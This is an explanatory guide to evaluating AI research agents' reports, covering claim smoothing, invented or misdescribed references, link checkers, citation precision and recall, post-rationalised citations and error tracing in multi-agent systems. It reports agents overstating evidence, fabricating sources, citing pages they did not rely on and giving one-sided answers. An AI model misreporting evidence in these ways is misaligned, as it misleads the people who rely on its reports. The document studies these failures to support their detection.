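FActScore checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, and VeriScore checks whether ten search results do. DeepFact's labels come closer to measuring whether the field accepts a claim, because a claim is not labeled "supported" if an equally credible source contradicts it. None of the three tests truth directly, so they can all pass a false claim if the whole field is wrong.

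Research agents often write conclusions that have some support but go beyond the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. For each main conclusion in a report, they had one agent collect passages from the cited documents that favour it, and another collect passages that limit or contradict it. An LLM judge rated how far the conclusion overstated the combined evidence. Seven systems wrote reports for four sets of questions, and the judge rated at least 22% of the conclusions as materially overstated for every system and question set. The share was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% or more for Google's research agent. The exact shares depend on the judge, but the gaps between systems are large.

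Such a conclusion could pass a check that looks for one supporting passage. "Bans raise marks" has support in the Indian trial, although that trial tested boxes for phones in college classrooms. Whether the cited source supports a sentence is a separate question, and the checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, gives one verdict on the citation and another on the fact. The checker's instructions also state that failing to obtain a source does not contradict the claim.

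A true claim can mislead. "No study has found that bans lower marks" would be true if nobody had studied the matter, but a hurried reader would take it as reassurance that they don't. *SoK* treats this as a limit on formal methods because the false belief comes from the reader's inference, not the sentence itself.

### Forecasts and judgements

Some sentences in a report can't be checked for truth. DeepFact classifies statements about the future, opinions, hypotheses and speculation about possible effects as unverifiable. VeriScore skips advice and subjective opinion.

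If the authority's report predicts that a ban will raise marks by 2029, a checker can test the numbers behind the prediction, but only the 2029 results can show whether it was right. One correct prediction would still be weak evidence that the reasoning was good. Waiting for the results will not settle a judgement such as "On balance, the evidence favours a ban", because two people who accept every fact in the report can still weigh those facts differently.

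The line between facts and judgements is not always clear. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which a man emphasises the support he received at work, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". He may have made the point about mentorship himself, which somebody could verify, or the writer may have added it. Min and colleagues found that Perplexity's product had copied a journalist's praise of an actor into a biography as though it were a fact. Attributing the praise to the journalist would have made the statement checkable.

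Leaving such sentences out of the count is reasonable, since a checker would otherwise have to guess. But a survey could then have a factual precision of 100% and still end in a bad recommendation, because the score covers only the 200 claims and not the advice to the authority.

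## Checking whether the cited sources exist

The authority's 120 references are easier to check than its 200 claims, because whether a source exists is a yes-or-no question and a program can look up most of the list in minutes. It is harder to tell an invented source from a real one that has moved or that the report describes badly.

### Invented, dead and misdescribed sources

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that nearly 300 papers from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 contain at least one hallucinated reference (one whose source never existed). Several other faults can also cause a link to fail or a title search to find nothing.

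| Fault | Example in the phone-ban survey | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated reference | A review that nobody wrote | No trace of it in any archive or index |
| Dead link | A ministry's page that has since gone offline | An archive holds an old copy |
| Real source, wrong details | A real trial with a reworded title or the wrong year | An index lists something very similar |
| Invented quotation | A real page that does not contain the quoted words | A search of the page finds no match |

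Whoever checks the citations can read the archived copy of a dead page or correct a wrong title, but can't recover a source that nobody wrote.

Real sources cited inaccurately can outnumber invented ones. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models supply the missing citations in 63,944 passages, then used a program to look up each title in a bibliographic database. A second model searched the web for 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles and found that 21 were real works the program had missed, 51 were real works under an inaccurate title, and 28 were fabrications. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, 73 of the 100 were fabrications. The paper counts inaccurate titles as hallucinations, which gives 79 for GPT-5.1 instead of 28. A published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes inaccurate titles.

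Some references mix details from different sources. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes references with real identifiers that lead to unrelated work, and others that combine the title of one real paper with details from other papers. No source matches the whole reference, even though each part looks right on its own.

### From a link to a verdict

The first two steps below follow *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). The third is the method that software for checking reference lists usually uses.

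1. A program requests the web address. If the reference has a DOI (a permanent code that redirects to a paper's current page), the program follows it and compares the title it finds with the title in the reference. An address that returns an error or fails to connect is "non-resolving".
2. The program looks up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is merely dead. If it has none, the address may be invented.
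3. The program searches for the title and authors in bibliographic indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It accepts close matches, since real references often contain small errors.
4. A person checks whatever is left, for instance by looking through the journal's own list of contents.

An error when opening a cited address is weak evidence that the source was invented, because many publishers block automated visitors. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to revisit 383 addresses that had returned the "forbidden" code, 403, and found that 99.7% belonged to live pages or to working sites that restricted access. A checker that treats every error as a sign of an invented source would therefore wrongly flag many real journal articles.

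The last step can take a lot of work. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong details and sources nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
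| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If five of the authority's 120 references were invented, RefChecker would flag all five at its tested rates, along with about 58 of the 115 real ones. A person could check the 63 flagged references in about two hours, at two minutes each. The test covered only three documents, and some of the false alarms came from errors in reading PDF files, which a report with ordinary web links would avoid. But the authority's survey probably cites government reports that the indexes don't cover, which would cause other false alarms.

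### How often research agents invent addresses

Rao and colleagues measured the problem in answers that ten systems had written to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses did not resolve. Between 3% and 13% were hallucinated, meaning that they did not resolve and the Wayback Machine had no copy. Five of the ten systems show the range:

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Dead |
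|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research mode | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

At these rates, the authority's 120 references would include about 16 invented ones from Google's agent or four from OpenAI's.

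Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents hallucinate a larger share of their URLs than models that run a single search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the research agents' URLs, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its URLs, which is below the average for single-search models.

The split between dead and hallucinated addresses hints at how a system produces its citations. A search engine's records are always slightly out of date, so a system that copies addresses from search results will sometimes cite a page that no longer exists. OpenAI's agent often cited such pages. None of the non-resolving addresses from GPT-4o with search had an archived copy, so none counted as dead. Rao and colleagues suggest that such models compose some addresses themselves instead of copying them.

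Models that cited more sources did not cite more reliably. In a second test, with questions from 32 academic and professional fields, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 URLs per question, and 4.2% of them did not resolve. GPT-5.1 gave 46, of which 8.5% did not resolve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 and had the highest failure rate, 9.4%. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results give no reason to treat a long reference list as a sign of quality.

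The figures have some weaknesses. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Rao and colleagues give a total of 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but their table of those systems adds up to 23,269. The larger number may include 13 systems they left out of the analysis.

Gaps in the archive are a more serious problem. Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but they acknowledge that the Wayback Machine has never copied some real pages. When such a page goes offline, their method counts it as hallucinated, which raises the rate. Only a manual check could show by how much.

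### Giving the agent a link checker

An agent can run the first two steps itself before it delivers the report. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line tool that labels a URL as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave three models the tool and 435 questions, and let the models replace bad links.

The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's table of outcomes is not quite consistent with these figures, since it lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated, for a total of 2.4%. For the other two models, both sets of figures are below 1%.

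Between 10% and 20% of the addresses remained "unknown", mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. In a separate sample of unknown addresses, 11% were dead when opened in a real browser. The tool also helps only if the model using it acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

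Rao and colleagues also propose letting an agent cite only pages that it has opened, which would prevent most invented URLs. A user with the agent's activity log can apply the same rule afterwards by looking for cited pages that the agent never opened.

### Newer rates

Rates from 2026 are mostly lower. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied much the same test to conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that 1–2% of the cited URLs were hallucinated. The chat answers had a handful of citations each, so the rate may not hold for a 60-page report.

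Some of those addresses came directly from search results. A search engine rarely lists a page that never existed, so at least some of the 1–2% were probably real pages that the archive had not saved.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested longer reports with citations. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 94% and 100% of links worked. The rest included paywalled and blocked pages, so fewer than 6% of links can have been invented. For the two models tested at different search depths, the share of working links stayed above 92% even when the agent could make 150 tool calls.

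Agents that search specialist databases may do even better. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents ten biomedical search tools, and only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations failed to resolve.

However, new models can still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models, and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined about half of the requests, so the rate among the requests it answered was about twice as high. The study suggests newer models may do better because their training data is more recent. More recent data would help a model that recalls references from memory, but Jeong's agents could look theirs up.

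Even a 1% rate of invented references matters in a long list. If each of the authority's 120 references had an independent 1% chance of being invented, the chance that all of them exist would be about 30% (0.99¹²⁰).

### Invented references in published papers

Nonexistent references come from research agents and also from people who paste a language model's citations into their own work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit led by Yian Yin's group at Cornell University, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint collections (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

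The audit looked for titles that do not exist:

1. A program extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The model extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and the program repeated the search. Now 1.54% were unmatched.
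4. The program looked for those titles in Google Scholar. It accepted a title if Google Scholar had a matching record, or if several papers consistently cited a work of that name.

Some real references fail all four steps, as some did before language models were widely used. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the rate of unmatched references, which was stable up to late 2022, as a baseline and attributed only the excess to hallucination. For example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were hallucinated, but the method could not identify which ones.

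By August 2025, the estimated rate of hallucinated references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That came to about 12,700 hallucinated references that month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central, of which Zhao and colleagues examined a 10% sample. They assumed that the trend continued until December, which gave an estimate of 146,932 for the whole year.

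The sharp rise is convincing, and it was largest in fields where the wording of papers suggests heavy use of AI. The exact total is less certain because a real paper cited under a badly garbled title would count as non-existent, and *Citing Less Critically* found many such citations among GPT-5.1's errors.

Topaz and colleagues found far fewer cases in another audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet* and summarised by Badalova and Mayr. They identified 4,046 fabricated references between January 2023 and February 2026, while Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so it would miss invented references that have neither, and it confirmed its findings manually. It still found a similar rise, from one affected paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

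Fabricated references in published papers also make the check less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists. A research agent could copy such a reference from a genuine article, and a program could then wrongly confirm it because several papers cite it. Anyone checking a doubtful reference should therefore look for the document itself.

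### The KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published "Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI", a report on customer experience with examples of organisations that supposedly used AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* made the report's faults public on 12 June 2026. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and invented citations, so it had a commercial interest in finding them.

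Going Concern, an accounting news site, quotes GPTZero's count of the report's 45 citations. Five accurately pointed to real sources, 28 pointed to real sources but had paraphrased titles or fake details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to identify.

GPTZero estimated that about half of the claims in KPMG's report were invented or attributed to the wrong company, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. KPMG had written that an Emirates chatbot named Sara changed passengers' bookings by itself, but Sara was a mobile assistant from 2023 that could not do this. The Swiss bank UBS called a passage about its use of AI agents factually incorrect.

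Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what the report said about them. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports that KPMG withdrew it and began an investigation. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* adds that the *Financial Times* verified the errors. The evidence for the false case studies therefore does not depend on GPTZero. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how much of the report AI produced.

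GPTZero claims that its tool for checking references is more than 99% accurate (Fortune, 2026). The tool may well be good, but this figure is hard to interpret because, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, a tool that accepted every reference in arXiv papers from August 2025 would have been about 99.6% accurate.

Most of KPMG's bad citations misdescribed real sources and were not hallucinated references in the strict sense, so a lenient program might have passed many of the 28. Checking the reference list also would not have shown what Sara could do. Somebody had to ask Emirates or read about the product to find that out.

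Another large consulting firm, Deloitte, was in this position before KPMG. It refunded the Australian government in 2025 after AI-generated content got into a taxpayer-funded report (Page, 2026, *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*).

### What the check proves

If a reference passes, the authority knows that the source exists. The automatic steps need little more than a few web requests per reference.

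If a reference fails this check, the sentence that cites it may still be true, but it needs another source. A reference confirmed to be made up is also a reason to distrust the rest of the document. Zhao and colleagues found 4.5 times as many hallucinated references in arXiv submissions that moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though the moderators do not systematically check references.

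Broken links will become a less useful warning as more agents check their own links. An agent with urlhealth can remove every broken link from a careless report without improving anything else, so a reference list without broken links would show only that the agent ran a link checker.

A real source may also be irrelevant. In one of Jeong's tests, a model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a record number in PubMed, the index of biomedical papers. The figure was roughly right, but the record was for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

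## Checking whether the cited sources support the text

A link checker would pass the vaccine citation in Jeong's test, and a fact-checker that searches the web might pass the sentence it is attached to. Somebody has to compare the sentence with the cited page to catch the fault.

Checking citations is a narrower task than checking truth because the agent has already named the page. The hard part is setting rules for how much of a sentence the page must support and which sentences each citation covers. Published scores run from 7% to 94%, and differences in these rules probably account for some of that range.

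### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed the basic test, called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would accept the statement "According to [the cited source], [the sentence]".

In one example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage never mentions his age, but a reader would accept that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, according to the passage. The test therefore allows a little arithmetic and common knowledge. The checker also needs to know the sentence's full meaning, since nobody can test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what date the sentence refers to.

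Whether *P* is correct is a separate question, which Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave to other measures.

### Citation recall and citation precision

For a whole report, the checker needs totals. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences needing support that their citations, taken together, fully support.
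- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if the other citations supply the rest and none of them is enough alone.

They had 34 people apply these definitions to four search products. A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023). ALCE passes the cited passages and the sentence to a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, which returns 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if it doesn't.

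Suppose one passage of the authority's survey has ten sentences that need support. Three of them have one good citation each and three have two, which makes six supported sentences and nine good citations. Three others each cite one page that does not support them, and the last sentence cites nothing. Citation recall is 6/10 (60%), and citation precision is 9/12 (75%).

If the agent deleted the three bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. Citation recall is calculated over the ten sentences the agent wrote, so despite its name, it does not measure how much of the topic the report covers.

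Later work varies the definitions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses the two measures as a reward for training agents, gives half a point for partial support. If the cited pages partly supported two of the four failed sentences, recall in the example would be 70% instead of 60%.

In 2023, the four search products averaged 51.5% for citation recall and 74.5% for citation precision. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, which is still a useful warning even though the products have changed a lot since then. Liu and colleagues suspect that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their sentences easy to support but less relevant to the question.

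### Supported sentences can be false

Whether a cited source supports a sentence is separate from whether the sentence is true. The table uses the survey of phone bans as its example, again with a hypothetical 2023 trial in secondary schools.

| | The cited source supports it | The cited source does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "In a trial in India, marks rose when students put their phones in a box", citing the University of Copenhagen's account of that trial | The same sentence, citing the American study of phone pouches |
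| **False** | "No randomised trial has been done in secondary schools", citing a 2019 review that reached this conclusion | "The trial in India took place in secondary schools", citing the University of Copenhagen's account, which places it in higher education |

The authority can fix the sentence that is true but unsupported by changing its citation. The sentence that is false but supported is harder to catch, because a careful reader who opens the review will find the same claim there.

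### Whether the agent used the source

A page can support a sentence even if the agent wrote the sentence from memory and looked for a citation afterwards. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the agent had retrieved the document, and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced what the agent wrote. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model writes something from memory, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then attaches a page that agrees. The citation is then correct but unfaithful.

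Readers cannot see it in the finished text, so researchers test for it by altering the sources. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the procedure:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage per sentence.
2. The experimenters copy four words from one of its sentences into a passage that it did not cite for that sentence.
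3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage for the same sentence, it was matching words and not relying on content.

In one run, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. The experimenters then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the altered summary, although the article was still available.

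The untrained base model followed the planted words for 9% to 15% of its sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three agents trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Wallat and colleagues reported rates of up to 57%, but they used a different and much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two figures are not comparable. All the models in the 2026 experiment had only seven billion parameters, so current research agents may behave differently.

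If the authority only wants to confirm one sentence, an unfaithful citation does little harm, since the cited page still supports the sentence. It does harm when the authority takes it as evidence of how the agent reached its conclusion. A conclusion drawn from memory, with one supporting study added, looks the same as a conclusion the agent drew after reading the study and its critics. Readers can easily make this mistake with reports from Anthropic's multi-agent system, because a separate model adds the citations at the end.

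### How FACT counts supported citations

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, introduced a measure named FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness) for research agents. The benchmark has 100 tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. FACT has four steps:

1. An LLM judge lists each statement in the report together with the address it cites.
2. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, the judge keeps one.
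3. A program fetches the text of each page.
4. The judge decides whether the page supports the statement, yes or no.

Citation accuracy is the fraction of a task's pairs that are supported, averaged over all tasks. Effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per task. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the judge agreed with 96% of their "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts.

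| Agent, spring 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Google | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 40.8 |

Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that a typical report from Google's agent had about 137 pairs, of which about 25 failed. A typical report from Perplexity's agent had about 35 pairs, of which three or four failed. Google's agent therefore gave the reader far more supported material but also far more bad citations.

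FACT is still in use, and Yu and colleagues adopted both measures for their 2026 analysis. But it checks only statements that have a citation. If 100 of the authority's 200 claims had citations and the sources supported 90 of those, citation accuracy would be 90%, and the other 100 claims would not affect it. Averaging by task can also overstate an agent's accuracy. If one report has two accurate citations out of two and another has 50 out of 100, the average is 75%, although only 52 of the 102 citations are accurate.

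### DeepTRACE

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare every statement in an answer with every source it lists, including sources that the statement does not cite. They fill in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation grid *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support grid *S*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Then

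citation accuracy = (cells that are 1 in both grids) / (cells that are 1 in *C*)

citation thoroughness = (cells that are 1 in both grids) / (cells that are 1 in *S*)

In their illustration, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and the support grid *S* contains ten 1s. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. A row with no 1s represents a statement that none of the listed sources supports.

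In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. Experts contributed 135 of the questions. The other 168 were debate questions, often with a slant, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They give the range of citation accuracy across systems as 40–80%, but GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored only 31.4%. OpenAI's research agent reached 79.1%. The paper gives two different figures for Google's agent, 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

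There are also reasons to be cautious about other figures. The judge's support verdicts correlated with human ones at only 0.62. For Perplexity's agent, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Both can be true only if most of the accurate citations accompanied irrelevant statements. Perplexity's agent had scored 90.2% on FACT a few months earlier. The questions, the judges and possibly the product had changed between the two tests, so neither number is a stable property of the agent.

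Many answers to the debate questions were one-sided, a fault that counting supported citations would not reveal. An answer was one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. Among the research modes, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% (OpenAI) to 94.8% (Microsoft's Copilot). If the authority asked why phone bans fail to raise marks, an agent could cite five studies that found no effect, describe each one accurately, and have 100% citation precision while leaving out every study that found an effect.

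### Sentences without a citation of their own

Writers often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences. For example, the survey might cite the account of the Indian trial in one sentence and continue, "Average marks rose by 0.073 standard deviations." The second sentence has no citation, but any reader can tell that it comes from the same account.

Han and colleagues built a way of handling this into *DEER*. For each sentence *sᵢ*, a language model identifies *R*(*sᵢ*), the earlier sentences that *sᵢ* depends on for its meaning. The checker then uses the citations

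*V*(*sᵢ*) = *C*(*sᵢ*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*sₖ*), for every *sₖ* in *R*(*sᵢ*)

where *C*(*s*) is the set of citations in sentence *s* itself. In the example, *C* is empty for the sentence about marks, but *V* contains the account of the Indian trial, and the checker can look there for the figure.

*DEER* sorts claims into six types. The checker verifies claims that have their own citation or whose support appears elsewhere in the report, and skips those that are structural, unverifiable or without identifiable support. The sorting is the weak step, with an F1 score of 65 to 69 out of 100, so the checker will sometimes skip a claim it should have checked.

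Checking is cheap once the claims are sorted. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 91.6 at $3.46 per 1,000 claims when it checked them in batches of 20. Checking claims one at a time cost almost four times as much and scored lower. At the batch price, checking the authority's 200 claims would cost about 70 cents, compared with $232 for the fullest check of truth against the open web.

### The study of 14 models

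Onweller and colleagues, whose figures for working links appeared in the discussion of invented sources, gave 14 models a search tool and drew on 130 research questions. For each cited sentence, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. They call the last result factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

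| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly all the links from the 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models worked, but the cited sources supported the text only 39% to 77% of the time. For the other three models, which have open weights, the range was 24% to 51%. A reader who clicks a few links and skims the pages will therefore greatly overrate the report.

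Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls two of the models could use to search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages were still on topic at least 92% of the time.

They attribute the fall to information overload, because a model that reads more pages has more chances to confuse them. Another possibility is that models write short answers with a few simple claims after two tool calls, and attempt more specific claims after 150. The experiment does not separate these explanations. The fall was also uneven, with GPT-5.4 dropping 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. Whatever the cause, an authority that asks for a more thorough search should not assume that the citations will improve.

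Two of the study's rules probably lower the scores. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the agent meant to leave without a source. The judge must also score each sentence 1 or 0, so a sentence whose cited page confirms everything except one date may score the same as a sentence whose cited page is irrelevant.

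Partial support is common, so the rule for counting it matters. Among the 4,649 real citations in Jeong's biomedical test, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The same agents could therefore score 37% or 84%, depending on whether the checker counts partial support as a pass.

One kind of partial support occurs when the report presents a related study as though it had already answered the question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested current systems for this error, and independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper was a near match for the question. When the systems checked their own claims separately, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. This remedy looks promising, but the sample is small. In the authority's survey, the equivalent error would be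 to present the trial in Indian colleges as a trial in schools.

### Finding which agent made the error

In a system with several agents, a searcher may summarise pages, a researcher may turn the summaries into notes, and a lead agent may write the report from the notes. An unsupported sentence could have gone wrong at any stage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, trace it by comparing what each agent wrote with what that agent had received. For one sentence, an LLM judge works through three tests:

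1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the agent has added something, and the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the citations in the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output. If they cover only some of the passages that the sentence needs, the error is insufficient citations.

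To trace an unsupported sentence in the final report, the judge first checks whether the agent that wrote it made an error. If not, the judge checks the agent that supplied the passages, and keeps moving back until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They also tested samples of up to about 200 sentences from each kind of agent, whether or not the sentences reached the report.

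| | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Researcher's sentences with an error | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Lead agent's sentences with an error | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final errors traced to the lead agent | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Final errors that were hallucinations | About 31% | About 11% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the researcher agent made errors more than twice as often as the lead agent, yet the method traced most of the final errors to the lead agent. The lead agent wrote the report, and many of the researcher's mistakes never reached it. The order of the tests probably inflates the lead agent's share of the errors, because the tracing stops at the first fault found. If the researcher invents a figure and the lead agent then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the lead agent.

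TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented statistics and cited pages that did not contain them. In the other two systems, most final errors were missing or incomplete citations, which are less serious because the material may still be correct.

Agents were most reliable when they handled one page at a time. AI-Q's searcher made errors in 3.8% of the extracts it copied from single pages and 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarise several pages.

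Based on that result, Hirsch and colleagues tried a fix. They gave AI-Q's lead agent the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and citation recall on 50 tasks rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information worked about as well. The standard errors are three to four points, so the true gain could be small. The judge's labels also matched those of human annotators on only 38 of 50 sentences. The method requires a record of what every agent read and wrote, which users of commercial products rarely have.

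### Combined claims, paywalls and wrong sources

Some sentences are supported only by several sources together. Rashkin and colleagues give the example that the three *Lord of the Rings* films last 558 minutes in total, which has to be checked against three separate running times. ALCE joins all the cited passages before judging the sentence, so it can handle this case. FACT and DeepTRACE judge each source separately, so all three citations would fail even though the total is correct. Such methods will therefore underrate an agent more when it synthesises more.

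A judge that combines sources may supply a step that none of them states. One source might show that a school banned phones in 2021 and another that its marks rose in 2022. Together they support "marks rose after the ban" but not "marks rose because of the ban". *CompareDR* instructs its judge that it may combine evidence from several sources but must not infer missing premises.

A checker cannot read sources behind a paywall, and studies handle this differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15% of pages that they could not open, while Onweller and colleagues counted such pages as failed links. *CompareDR* has a separate verdict for insufficient material. Suppose that 18 of the authority's 120 references are behind paywalls and that 80 of the other 102 support the text. The share of references that support the text is 78% if the checker excludes the 18, and 67% if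 it counts them as failures. Hirsch and colleagues avoid the problem by using their system's saved copy of the text that the agent received during its search. A user without such a record may need a university library to read the sources.

The third difficulty is that the source may be wrong. A sentence that repeats the source's error passes the "according to" test, as it should. Only a separate check of whether the claim is true, such as the one in *CompareDR*, can catch the error. *CompareDR* also does not accept a bad citation just because other sources support the claim.

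It also matters whether the report asserts a source's claim as its own or only attributes it to the source. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* gave agents files with fabricated claims and had a judge decide whether each report adopted those claims as its own answer. A report that quoted a false claim, attributed it to the file or contrasted it with better evidence did not count as misled. By the same reasoning, "A 2019 review found no randomised trial in secondary schools" stays true after the 2023 trial, while "No randomised trial has been done in secondary schools" does not. An authority deciding whether to pay for a trial could still draw the wrong conclusion from the first sentence.

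## Measuring what a report leaves out

The checks on claims and citations start from what is on the page, but a missing study leaves no trace there. To measure coverage, somebody needs an answer key, which is a list of what a complete report would contain, made without relying on the report itself. If *S* is the set of items in the report and *G* is the set in the key, then

coverage = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

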